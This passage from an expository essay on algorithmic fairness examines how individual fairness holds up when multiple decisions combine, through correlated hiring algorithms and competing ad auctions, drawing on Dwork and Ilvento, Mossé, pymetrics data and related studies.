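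The choice between the two ratios can also reverse a conclusion about whether inequality is growing. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, gives mammogram rates for American women over 40. Between 1990 and 1998, the share who had had a mammogram rose from 52.7 to 68.0 per cent for white women and from 45.2 to 60.2 per cent for Hispanic women. The ratio of the two groups' chances of having had one fell from 1.17 to 1.13, but the ratio for not having had one rose from 1.16 to 1.24. Scanlan explains that this usually happens as an outcome becomes more common, even if the forces that disadvantage one group have not changed.

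Extra applications also raise both people's chances of a positive outcome toward 1, so the ratio of those chances must approach 1 too. The fall from 2 to 1.68 in the table therefore isn't evidence that anyone has treated the two people more equally.

*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* advises decision-makers to define the outcome consistently when they compare relative inequality. This prevents them from switching to whichever ratio looks better, but leaves open which ratio to use. For college places, the serious harm is having no place, which is a reason to compare the chances of rejection. At one college, v is 1.8 times as likely as u to be rejected (0.9 against 0.5), and v is 5.8 times as likely to be rejected by all three. Combining the decisions therefore increases the inequality by this ratio, as it did by the difference.

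### The kinship with differential privacy

The ratio version closely resembles differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. An analysis meets the standard if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε), where ε is a small number the designer chooses. Dwork and colleagues show that this is a special case of their fairness definition, in which databases take the place of people and the distance between two databases is ε times the number of records by which they differ.

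Privacy researchers also deal with composition. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer who can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The total reveals little by itself, but if it rises the day a woman is hired, the employer can infer that she is pregnant. The remedy is to add random noise to each total. If k independent analyses each satisfy the standard with ε, together they satisfy it with kε. The proof multiplies ratios, as Mossé's does for the all-required rule.

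Steinke also explains why privacy researchers do not rely on differences. Suppose an analysis picks one person at random from a database of 1,000 and publishes that person's entire record. Replacing any one record changes the probabilities by at most 0.001, so a limit on differences would have to be below 0.001 to rule this out, and a limit that strict would also rule out useful analyses. Similarly, the university that gives some applicants a chance of 0.02 and others none passes the difference version because the chances differ by only 0.02.

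Dwork and Ilvento give two reasons for regulators to be wary of borrowing privacy's rules for adding up losses. First, privacy loss is expected to grow with each release of information, but unfairness can grow or shrink as decisions are added, depending on how they combine. Second, privacy has a single loss to track, while fairness may involve several tasks with separate limits, and an increase that is harmless for one task could be disastrous for another.

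The mathematics carries over. If the ratio limit covers both acceptances and refusals, the sum of the distances limits the ratio for any outcome that depends on independent decisions. But the sum is harder to interpret for fairness than for privacy. A privacy designer can choose a total ε for the whole system and divide it among the analyses. D is supposed to reflect how different two people are, and they don't become more different because more colleges consider them. There is also usually no designer to divide a total among the colleges.

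### When someone has no chance

Under the ratio version, if v has no chance of a yes, then no one at a finite distance from v has any chance either, because any multiple of zero is zero. A medical school that wants to reject everyone without a science qualification would have to either place those applicants at an infinite distance from the rest or give each of them some chance. That chance could be small if D is large. For example, if one applicant has a chance of 0.5, another at a distance of 6.2 can have a chance as low as 0.001.

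Privacy research has a way around this problem. *Inference Privacy* (2024) gives a version of differential privacy that, like individual fairness, uses distances between individual inputs, and adds a small allowance δ to the limit. Applied to admissions, the rule becomes

p_u ≤ exp(D(u,v)) × p_v + δ.

If v has no chance, u may now have a chance of up to δ. Steinke describes δ as the level below which we can ignore unlikely events, and suggests a value of one in a million or less for privacy.

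In admissions, the allowance would have to be small enough to stay negligible after many decisions. With δ at 0.001, a hundred colleges could each give u a chance of 0.001 and v no chance, and u would then have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one place. Mossé's objection to the difference version therefore still applies, on a smaller scale. With δ at one in a million, u's overall chance would be only one in 10,000.

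### Averages for groups

The ratio version also limits how differently a decision-maker can treat two groups, if we compare the geometric means of their members' chances. The geometric mean of n chances is the nth root of their product. Chances of 0.2 and 0.8 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, because a chance below the average lowers the geometric mean more than an equally distant chance above the average raises it. Mossé prefers the geometric mean because treating one member of a group well should not fully make up for treating another badly. In 2010 the United Nations adopted it for the Human Development Index for a similar reason.

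Mossé's result is easiest to see for two groups of the same size. If each member of one group is paired with a member of the other so that the average distance is as small as possible, the ratio of the groups' geometric means is at most e raised to the power of that average distance. For two pairs at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 0.2, so one group's geometric mean can be at most 22 per cent higher than the other's.

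Under the all-required rule with independent decisions, a group's overall geometric mean is the product of its geometric means at the separate stages, so two groups with equal geometric means at every stage also have equal geometric means overall. Ordinary averages don't have this property. If one group has two members, one with a chance of 0.2 at both of two stages and the other with 0.8 at both, and everyone in a second group has a chance of 0.5 at both, the groups' averages are equal at each stage, but their overall averages are 0.34 and 0.25.

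However, equal geometric means don't guarantee groups equal shares of the places. A group with chances of 0.2 and 0.8 has the same geometric mean as one with 0.4 and 0.4, but it can expect a quarter more places. Chances of zero are a problem here too, as Mossé notes. If one member of each group has no chance, both geometric means are zero, and the groups count as equal no matter how the decision-maker treats everyone else.

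## When the decisions about one person are linked

The limits given so far on combined decisions, for both differences and ratios, assume that the decisions are independent. Dwork and Ilvento's formula for the at-least-one rule relies on this assumption when it multiplies a person's separate chances of refusal to get the chance of refusal everywhere. But if ten employers buy the same screening software, a refusal by one makes refusals by the other nine more likely. Testing each employer separately can't reveal this link, because it shows only how often each one says yes.

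Suppose u and v are at distance 0 and both apply to ten firms, each of which gives either of them a 0.1 chance of an interview. For u, a single draw settles all ten answers, so she gets ten interviews one time in ten and otherwise none. For v, the draw picks one of the ten firms, and only that firm says yes. Every firm treats the two alike, yet u has a 0.1 chance of at least one interview and v is certain of one. (Calculations without a named source are the author's own.)

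The sum bound would put the overall gap at 0, but the actual gap is 0.9. Mossé's result on ratios also fails, since it would require u and v to have equal overall chances, and v's chance is ten times u's. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many firms share a draw.

| How the ten answers about a person are linked | Chance of at least one interview |
|---|---|
| One draw settles all ten | 0.100 |
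| Two draws settle five each | 0.190 |
| Five draws settle two each | 0.410 |
| Ten separate draws (independent decisions) | 0.651 |
| Exactly one firm always says yes | 1.000 |

The average number of interviews is one in every row, so counting interviews would not reveal the difference either. The last row requires more coordination than most markets have. But if the same software judges u at every firm while separate human readers judge v, u's chance of getting at least one interview could be 0.1 and v's 0.651, a gap of 0.551 between two people who should have equal prospects.

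In general, the chance of at least one yes can lie anywhere from the largest of the separate chances up to their sum, or up to 1 if the sum exceeds 1. The chance of passing under the all-required rule depends just as much on how the decisions are linked. Someone with a 0.5 chance at each of two stages passes both half the time if the answers always agree, and never if they always disagree. Chances of 0.5 and 0 violate any finite limit on the ratio between them.

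### A condition that restores the limits

The sum bound holds again if the firms can be put in some order so that, whenever the earlier firms have given u and v the same answers, the chances of u and v at the next firm differ by at most D for that firm.

The earlier proof, in which each decision-maker uses one random number for both people, then still works. As long as the two lists of answers match, the next answers differ with probability at most D, so the lists diverge with probability at most the sum of the distances.

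Under the at-least-one rule, only histories made up entirely of refusals matter, because a single yes settles the outcome. In the example, the first firm is fair. But after one refusal, u has no chance at the second firm and v has a one in nine chance. After nine refusals, v is certain of an interview at the tenth firm and u still has no chance. Each firm is fair on average over all histories but unfair within almost every one of them. If the chances after each run of refusals satisfy a limit on ratios, Mossé's result for the at-least-one rule holds here too, because a person's overall chance depends only on those chances.

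### One draw for everybody

Linked decisions can still be individually fair if the links work the same way for everyone. Suppose the three colleges in the earlier example share one random number between 0 and 1, and each admits everyone whose chance there is at least that number. The chance of at least one offer is then 0.5 for u and 0.1 for v. The gap is 0.4, the same as at a single college, whereas independent decisions produced a gap of 0.604.

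A shared draw also works when colleges give the same person different chances. An applicant's overall chance is then the highest of their separate chances. At the college where u's chance is highest, v's chance is at most D lower, so v's overall chance is at most D lower than u's. The same holds with u and v swapped, so the overall gap never exceeds D. A shared draw also removes the advantage of applying widely, since u's twin, who applies to one college, now has the same 0.5 chance as u.

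The drawback is that an applicant refused by one of the three colleges is refused by all three. The chance of having no place rises from 0.125 to 0.5 for u and from 0.729 to 0.9 for v. Both applicants are worse off, but the system has improved by the standard of individual fairness, because that standard compares people with one another and sets no minimum for anyone.

### Early studies of shared algorithms

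Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied how it affects the quality of decisions. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm.

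Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used their own evaluators. With a shared ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list, whereas a fresh ranking may put somebody else first. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either is a better choice on average than the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which does better to meet again and rerank the remaining candidates than to hire the runner-up from its first meeting.

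That result concerns employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, instead studied the people whom every system fails. They divided the share of such people by the share expected if the systems failed independently, so a value above 1 means more shared failure than expected. To test whether shared training data raises this value, they built models from German loan records and US census records, with separate models to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on a different sample.

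Sharing the data generally led to more shared failures. Error rates hardly changed, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The excess of shared failures was also larger for individuals than for racial groups. But sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, models built from the same pretrained model failed together less than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

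*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares the errors of three commercial systems for each of three tasks (recognising spoken commands, emotions in faces and the sentiment of a text) on eleven data sets. On every set, all three systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken commands, the systems got 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent of the recordings wrong. With independent errors, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent.

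Improving one system did little for the people every system got wrong. These cases made up 27 per cent of the errors the system could have corrected, but only about 10 per cent of those it did correct. In one instance, an Amazon system corrected 303 errors, and in each case at least one competitor had already been right.

Toups and colleagues also compared programs that diagnose skin disease from photographs. The programs were more likely to be all correct or all wrong about a patient with darker skin, while the agreement among human dermatologists did not vary with skin tone. As in the example of u and v, the programs' answers were more tightly linked for some people than for others.

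Shared failure can exceed the independence baseline used in these studies even without the kind of link that breaks the sum bound. Suppose half of all applicants have a 0.9 chance of acceptance at each of two firms, the other half have a 0.1 chance, and the firms decide independently on each applicant. Each firm refuses half the applicants, so the baseline for refusal by both is 25 per cent. The actual rate is 41 per cent, because the weaker applicants are usually refused by both firms.

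Toups and colleagues chose the baseline knowing that some cases may be harder than others. They argue that what is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another, and people had no trouble labelling many of the faces that all three systems got wrong. This is a fair reason to use the baseline to measure how often the same cases fail, but it doesn't separate the excess due to links between decisions from the excess due to differences between people.

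### Shared hiring software

The best evidence about real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for 156 employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is based on its records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then recommends them or not, and employers rarely consider anyone it doesn't recommend. On average the models turned down 41.8 per cent of applications.

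Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. If the models had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4 per cent received no recommendation, which is also more than independence would predict, but that is only about 21 people.

Here, people differ, and the decisions about each person are also plausibly linked. The company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application within 330 days, so a bad result after a sleepless night counts in every application during that period, much as u's ten answers all depended on one draw. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer, and an applicant scored twice by the same model gets the same score both times.

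For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what we would expect if the companies had decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to centralised screening. But the economists had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that make the same people fail repeatedly. Real applicants differ, so some excess would probably remain at pymetrics even if every employer judged them independently. The records contain no separate measure of ability that would show how much.

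Because software can judge the same person any number of times, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52. In a more realistic test, applicants tried a random selection of positions connected to their own through shared applicants. It took 25 applications per person to bring the share refused everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Applying more widely would therefore have helped almost everyone, but a person whom the software tends to mark down needs many more applications than if the decisions were independent.

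### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid the problem by buying from different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether this would make much difference, using answers from more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The difficulty of a question more easily explains why two models both get it wrong than why they choose the same wrong answer, although some wrong options may be more plausible than others.

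The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. But a random ranking ignores merit, and firms that judged merit well and independently would also turn down some of the same people.

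Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of the agreement. They asked ten language models to choose between two applicants in 760 pairs, and varied the name and graduation date of one applicant in each pair to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more often than not. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen about 1 per cent of the time. The rate was 5.6 per cent before post-training, the stage of training that turns a model into a useful assistant, and 17.3 per cent after it.

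Most of the extra agreement had nothing to do with race, sex or age. After post-training, the models' decisions depended more on how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job, so the models agreed more often. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants, and the models excluded 20.1 per cent of the older versions and 14.5 per cent of the younger ones. Most similarity measures would put two versions of an applicant that differ only in graduation date at a distance of about 0, so their chances of exclusion should have been nearly equal.

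Each applicant in this experiment faced a single rival, so an excluded applicant kept losing to the same rival and might have beaten someone else. The models were also fairly small and fit on one graphics processor. The study is better evidence of how training can align the judgements of different models than of how many real applicants they would exclude.

### What is wrong with refusal everywhere

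Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. If one employer's software rejects an applicant because of some quirk, she can apply to another employer. Creel and Hellman object when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, because the quirk may then exclude her from a broad range of opportunities. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), their objection applies even to systems that are accurate overall. That paper describes a shared algorithm as a bottleneck, a narrow point through which people must pass to reach many careers.

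In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues support the objection with the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that a just society is one whose members can relate to each other as equals. A person whom no employer will interview cannot choose an occupation or gain recognition for productive work, and so cannot take part in society on equal terms. This harm occurs when someone loses access to all jobs, not just one among many.

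This complaint doesn't depend on a comparison with anyone else. If every firm refuses v, v is shut out whether or not u is too. Individual fairness only compares how people are treated, so it can't capture this complaint, and a shared draw can satisfy individual fairness perfectly while making the exclusion worse.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm does not necessarily leave more people without work. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however the firms choose. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up, so a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another.

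This reply is strong when the number of jobs is fixed and employers fill them all, but it is much weaker for credit. If every bank relies on the same faulty score, a creditworthy borrower goes without a loan, and no other borrower necessarily gains. The reply also fails when firms would rather leave a job empty than hire anyone below a set score. Hedden and Raghavan object that this assumes there are fewer jobs under a shared algorithm, but for some employers that may be true.

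They also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a particular person or group. Suppose two firms hire in turn, and each hires one of three candidates using a random ranking. A given candidate ends up jobless in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one third either way. The answer depends on what we assume about bias. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one is certain to exclude a whole group if jobs are scarce enough. If no algorithm does so, sharing is safe, but separate algorithms could still exclude a group by accident.

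Another worry is that the same people will be out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance. That may be true, but pymetrics kept its game results for 330 days, so a job seeker could be judged on old results for most of a year.

They take most seriously the objection that nobody may ever discover a shared algorithm's mistakes. If it undervalues a good candidate, nobody hires her, so there is no new evidence to correct the estimate. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options, each person taking whichever had done better so far. Groups that did not share information with one another were collectively more likely to identify the better option than a population that pooled all its information, because the separate groups tried different options.

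### Separate lotteries as a remedy

Jain and colleagues, whose case for lotteries rests partly on Broome's theory of fairness, also argue for randomising scarce allocations because when many decision-makers keep choosing the same candidates, they learn nothing about the rest. In an unpublished paper that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably reject the whole arrangement if some alternative imposing little burden would reduce exclusion and not merely move it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for individual firms to randomise.

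This works only if the firms make their draws separately. Suppose ten firms use the same software and agree to give each applicant just below the cut-off a 0.1 chance of an interview. If the supplier makes one draw per applicant and sends the result to all ten firms, 90 per cent of these applicants are still rejected everywhere. With ten separate draws, the figure is 35 per cent.

But separate draws bring back the growing gap that a shared draw avoids. The next table uses the same three colleges as before, which give u a chance of 0.5 and v a chance of 0.1. In its last row, the colleges coordinate so that their offers to the same person overlap as little as possible.

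| How the colleges draw | u's chance of a place | v's chance of a place | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 5.0 |
| Separate draws | 0.875 | 0.271 | 0.604 | 3.2 |
| As little overlap as possible | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 3.3 |

Each step down the table gives both applicants a better chance and widens the gap between them. A regulator who limits the gap to 0.4 would have to require the shared draw, the arrangement that is worst for v. Limiting the ratio of the two chances to 4 would instead rule out the shared draw and allow the other two arrangements. If the concern is that people are shut out altogether, limiting the ratio is more sensible here.

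The gains in the table come from offers that would otherwise have gone to someone who already had one. These gains hold for interviews or loans, where a firm doesn't replace a duplicate offer. When colleges refill every place that an applicant turns down, a lottery mostly changes who is left out.

Hedden and Raghavan question whether a lottery is fair to the stronger candidates. They find that Broome gives little argument for weighted lotteries, and they think fairness may instead require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. They add that even if chances of 0.9 and 0.1 were ideal for two candidates, giving the job to the stronger one would be closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

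Individual fairness ranks those two options in the opposite order. If D between the candidates is 0.8, the coin toss is fair and choosing one of them with certainty is not, because the rule only limits how differently people are treated. Someone who wants a lottery to reflect merit must therefore add a requirement that people's odds follow the strength of their claims.

It is also unclear who would run such lotteries. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2022 that no single organisation causes a person's exclusion everywhere, and an organisation acting alone often can't prevent it. An employer that randomises will make some weaker hires, while much of the benefit goes to applicants and other employers. A software supplier could make separate draws for all its clients at almost no expense, but those clients are paying it to find the highest-scoring candidates.

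## When decision-makers compete for the same person

At the colleges in the earlier examples, one acceptance never stood in the way of another. Advertisers are in a different position. If an employer and a shop both want to show u an advertisement and the page has room for only one, at most one of them can succeed. Dwork and Ilvento call this the single-slot composition problem. It arises wherever different activities need the same person at the same time, for instance when a school holds soccer and orchestra practice in the same hour. (Competition among people for a limited number of places is a separate problem.)

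A job advertisement and a household-goods advertisement do different things for the people who see them, so there is no single overall outcome to judge. Dwork and Ilvento therefore require fairness for each task separately. The difference between u's and v's chances of actually seeing the job advertisement may not exceed the distance between u and v under the measure for jobs, and the same rule applies to household goods with their own measure. If one person wants a washing machine more than another does, that can't justify a difference in how often they see the job advertisement. The system may also leave the advertising space empty.

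### How one fair advertiser makes another unfair

Suppose u and v are equally suited to a job, so the distance between them is 0, and an employer bids for each with probability 0.8. A household-goods advertiser bids for u with probability 0.7 and for v with probability 0.1, perhaps because u has just moved house. These bids are fair if the advertiser's own measure puts u and v at least 0.6 apart. The two advertisers decide independently, and the household-goods advertiser always outbids the employer.

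Then u sees the job advertisement only if the employer bids and its rival doesn't, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. For v the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. So v is three times as likely to see it, even though the employer treated the two identically and its rival also followed the rule.

The gap of 0.48 is within the sum bound of 0 + 0.6. But the 0.6 comes from the measure for household goods, which should have no bearing on jobs. If the rival had bid for both people with the same probability, say 0.4, each would have seen the job advertisement with probability 0.48, and competition would not have harmed fairness.

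Unfairness can arise even if the rival doesn't win every time. If a coin toss decides whenever both bid, the chances of seeing the job advertisement are 0.52 and 0.76. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial similarity measures, and any tie-breaking rule, there are decision-makers who are each fair alone but unfair in combination.

The proof is easiest to follow when the rival always wins. If p is the rival's chance of bidding for a person and q is the employer's, the gap in chances of seeing the job advertisement is

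(q_u − q_v) + (p_v q_v − p_u q_u).

The first bracket is the gap the employer intended, and the second is the effect of competition. When u and v are at distance 0 for jobs, the first bracket is 0, but the second is not 0 if the rival bids for them with different chances. When the measure for jobs permits a gap, the employer can use all of it in u's favour, and the total gap then exceeds the limit if the rival takes more from v than from u. The rival can always do this, because the difference version lets it bid for one person many times as often as for another. For example, suppose the distance for jobs is 0.2, and q is 0.6 for u and 0.4 for v. If the rival bids for u with a chance of 0.1 and for v with a chance of 0.4, u and v see the job advertisement with chances of 0.54 and 0.24, a gap of 0.30 where only 0.2 is allowed. Under other tie-breaking rules the effect of competition is smaller,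 but a suitably unequal pair of chances still pushes some gap over its limit.

Dwork and Ilvento fix the tie-breaking rule first and then look for decision-makers who defeat it. Someone who already knows the advertisers' chances can sometimes choose a rule that avoids the unfairness. In the first example, if the employer won six out of seven ties over u and none over v, both would see the job advertisement with a chance of 0.72. The theorem also does not show how often fair advertisers produce unfair results when nobody has picked them to defeat the rule.

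An employer that notices the problem may respond by reaching men and women at equal average rates, but Dwork and Ilvento warn that this can hide the problem. Suppose a fifth of the women in an audience are new mothers, and household-goods advertisers outbid the employer for 90 per cent of them and for nobody else. If the employer bids for each person with probability 0.5, it reaches 50 per cent of the men but only 41 per cent of the women. Raising the probability for women to 0.61 lets it reach half of each sex, but it then reaches 61 per cent of the other women and only 6 per cent of the new mothers.

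A decision-maker can also use competition to hide discrimination. Dwork and Ilvento imagine an employer that wants men for a technical role. It aggressively advertises a second role, managing teams, to people whose résumés stress teamwork, more of whom are women. The employer has only one management post to fill, but the advertisement for it fills the space where those women would have seen the technical one.

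### Seminar or pizza

To gauge how common and how large the violations might be, Dwork and Ilvento simulated a university that can invite each student either to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch across campus at the same hour. They gave each of 100 imaginary students two unrelated scores, one for the seminar and one for pizza. They drew the scores from a normal distribution centred on 0.5 and moved any score below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit. The distance between two students for an event was the difference between their scores for it.

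They then used linear programming to find a fair set of chances for each event that favoured students with high scores and led to at most 30 seminar invitations and 40 pizza invitations on average. Finally, they combined the two sets under five tie-breaking rules and averaged the results over 100 random groups of students, or 150 for the rules under which one event always wins. In the table, the excess is how far a gap exceeds the distance between the two students.

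| Who wins a tie | Invitation | Pairs in violation | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar, always | Pizza | 23.0% | 0.061 | 0.350 |
| Pizza, always | Seminar | 19.8% | 0.069 | 0.387 |
| Either, by coin toss | Pizza | 20.5% | 0.030 | 0.173 |
| | Seminar | 14.0% | 0.034 | 0.185 |
| Pizza, with a chance equal to the pizza score | Pizza | 41.8% | 0.032 | 0.115 |
| | Seminar | 21.0% | 0.067 | 0.413 |
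| Pizza, with a chance equal to the seminar score | Pizza | 25.0% | 0.043 | 0.284 |
| | Seminar | 16.3% | 0.036 | 0.230 |

An event that always wins keeps its chances of inviting each student unchanged, so the first two rules cause violations only for the other event. The coin toss roughly halves the excess but spreads violations to both events. The fourth rule produces the largest share of violations, although it sounds considerate because the students who like pizza most are the most likely to get it. It leaves those students' pizza invitations almost intact and takes many away from students who like pizza less, which widens gaps that were already as large as the measure allowed.

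Even the lowest figure, 14 per cent, is about 690 of the 4,950 pairs. Allowing a small tolerance would not help much, because the largest excess is above 0.2 in five of the eight rows. The largest excess in each row is an average of the worst case in each run, and the worst single case was above 0.55.

The simulation partly addresses the doubt the theorem leaves, since Dwork and Ilvento did not choose the students or their chances in order to produce a failure. But the percentages depend on the design, because the linear program gives each organiser a reason to use as much of the permitted gap as possible.

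### What studies of real advertising show

Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* analyses the closest real counterpart to the job example, a field test of an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertisement was meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it. Advertisers especially value younger women as an audience, so showing them advertisements costs more, and a system that buys the cheapest views shows the advertisement more often to men. Lambrecht and Tucker call this crowding out. The mechanism is the same as in the job example, except that a higher price takes the place of a rival that always wins.

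Other studies found similar patterns but could not trace them to competition. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used a program that ran browsers with different settings and recorded the advertisements Google showed them. Browsers with the gender set to female received fewer instances of an advertisement related to high-paying jobs. The researchers could not tell which of Google, the advertisers, other websites or other users had contributed to the difference.

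Skewed delivery may also have causes other than competition. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found skewed delivery on Facebook even when advertisers targeted a broad audience. They attribute it partly to market effects and partly to the platform's predictions of which advertisements are relevant to whom. The advertiser's budget and the advertisement's content each significantly affected delivery.

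The way Meta, Facebook's parent company, runs its auctions shows why the causes are hard to separate. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that each advertisement competes on its total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose an employer bids 2 for both u and v, the quality score is 0, and Meta estimates their action rates at 0.05 and 0.04. The employer's ad then has a total value of 0.10 for u and 0.08 for v. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.09 for both people, u sees the job ad and v doesn't, even though no competitor has distinguished between them. An outsider who sees only the result can't tell this case from one in which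 the rival bid more for v.

There is good evidence that competition skews ad delivery, but much less on how far it violates individual fairness, because these studies compare groups, such as men and women. To find a violation between two individuals, researchers would need a measure of how similar the two are for the job and an estimate of each person's chance of seeing the advertisement. They would also need to check that each advertiser was fair on its own, since otherwise the unfairness might not come from the combination.

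### Choosing the task before the person

The simplest solution is to remove the conflict. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a school that offers free breakfasts and a test preparation class at the same time. Hungry students will choose breakfast, so the school should hand out breakfasts they can take to class. Similarly, a web page can sometimes fit a second advertisement, but its space is limited.

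Where the conflict has to stay, Dwork and Ilvento propose a procedure called RandomizeThenClassify:

1. Give each task a fixed probability, the same for every person.
2. When a person arrives, draw one task at random with those probabilities.
3. Ask only the decision-maker for that task whether it wants the person.
4. If it says yes, it gets the slot. If it says no, the slot stays empty.

If the draw picks the job advertisement half the time, u and v each see it with a chance of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. In general, the procedure multiplies everyone's chance for a task by the probability that the draw picks that task. This multiplies the gap between any two people's chances by the same probability, so no gap can grow. The decision-makers don't need to coordinate or reveal how they judge people.

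The guarantee depends on the fourth step, even though that step looks wasteful. If the platform offered each refused slot to the other advertiser, u would see the job advertisement with probability 0.52 and v with probability 0.76, the same as with the coin toss. The household-goods advertiser refuses v more often than it refuses u, so v would see the job advertisement in more of the refused slots.

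RandomizeThenClassify therefore leaves the advertising space empty much more often. In the first example, the page showed u an advertisement 94 per cent of the time and v 82 per cent of the time. Under RandomizeThenClassify, these figures fall to 75 and 45 per cent. In the simulation with seminars and pizza, the procedure reduced expected utility by about half. Raising every student's chances by 10 per cent before the draw cut the loss to about 40 per cent. With ten equally likely tasks, each decision-maker would consider only a tenth of the people.

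Some of this loss is avoidable. A draw that picks each of two tasks half the time also halves every gap, so each decision-maker could start with gaps of up to twice the distance and still end within the limit. Each could then favour its best candidates more strongly, though anyone who examined one decision-maker alone would conclude that it was breaking the rule.

Dwork and Ilvento's other repair leaves the stronger competitor's decisions unchanged and has the weaker one adjust its own to compensate. In the example, u has a 0.3 chance of being free for the employer and v has a 0.9 chance. When v is free, the employer considers her only one time in three, so it considers both people equally often. The repair works only if everyone has some chance of being free and the employer knows that chance. This information may reveal private facts about people, and rivals have little reason to share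 it.

| Arrangement | Job advertisement (u, v) | Household goods (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Household goods always wins | 0.24, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.10 |
| Coin toss | 0.52, 0.76 | 0.42, 0.06 |
| RandomizeThenClassify, half each | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.05 |
| Employer compensates | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.70, 0.10 |
| Job always wins | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.14, 0.02 |

Compensation makes the job advertisement fair by bringing v down to u's level, which helps nobody. Giving the employer priority is far better for both people. It isn't fair in general, because two people who want household goods equally but differ in their suitability for the job would then see different numbers of household-goods advertisements, but few people would mind that. Where only one of the competing tasks matters much to people's lives, putting it first may be sensible, and the main cost is the money the platform loses by turning down higher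 bids. This doesn't work when both tasks matter, such as when an employer competes with a mortgage lender.

### Auctions that don't magnify small differences

RandomizeThenClassify ignores how much each advertiser would pay. Other researchers look for auctions that are fair and still favour high bids.

In an ordinary auction the highest bid wins, so a tiny difference can decide who wins. Suppose employer A bids 1.10 to advertise to Alice and 1.00 to advertise to Bob, while employer B bids 1.00 for Alice and 1.10 for Bob. Alice sees only A's advertisement and Bob sees only B's. If B offers a much better job, Alice has a serious complaint, although each employer values her and Bob almost equally.

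Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, propose showing each advertisement with a probability proportional to its bid. Alice then sees A's advertisement with probability 1.10/2.10, or 0.524, and Bob sees it with probability 0.476, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.048. The paper proves that if no advertiser's bids on two people differ by more than a factor of (1 + D)/(1 − D), the total variation distance between the distributions of advertisements the two people see is at most D. The platform doesn't need to know D, because an auditor can check the bids against it and the auction adds no unfairness of its own.

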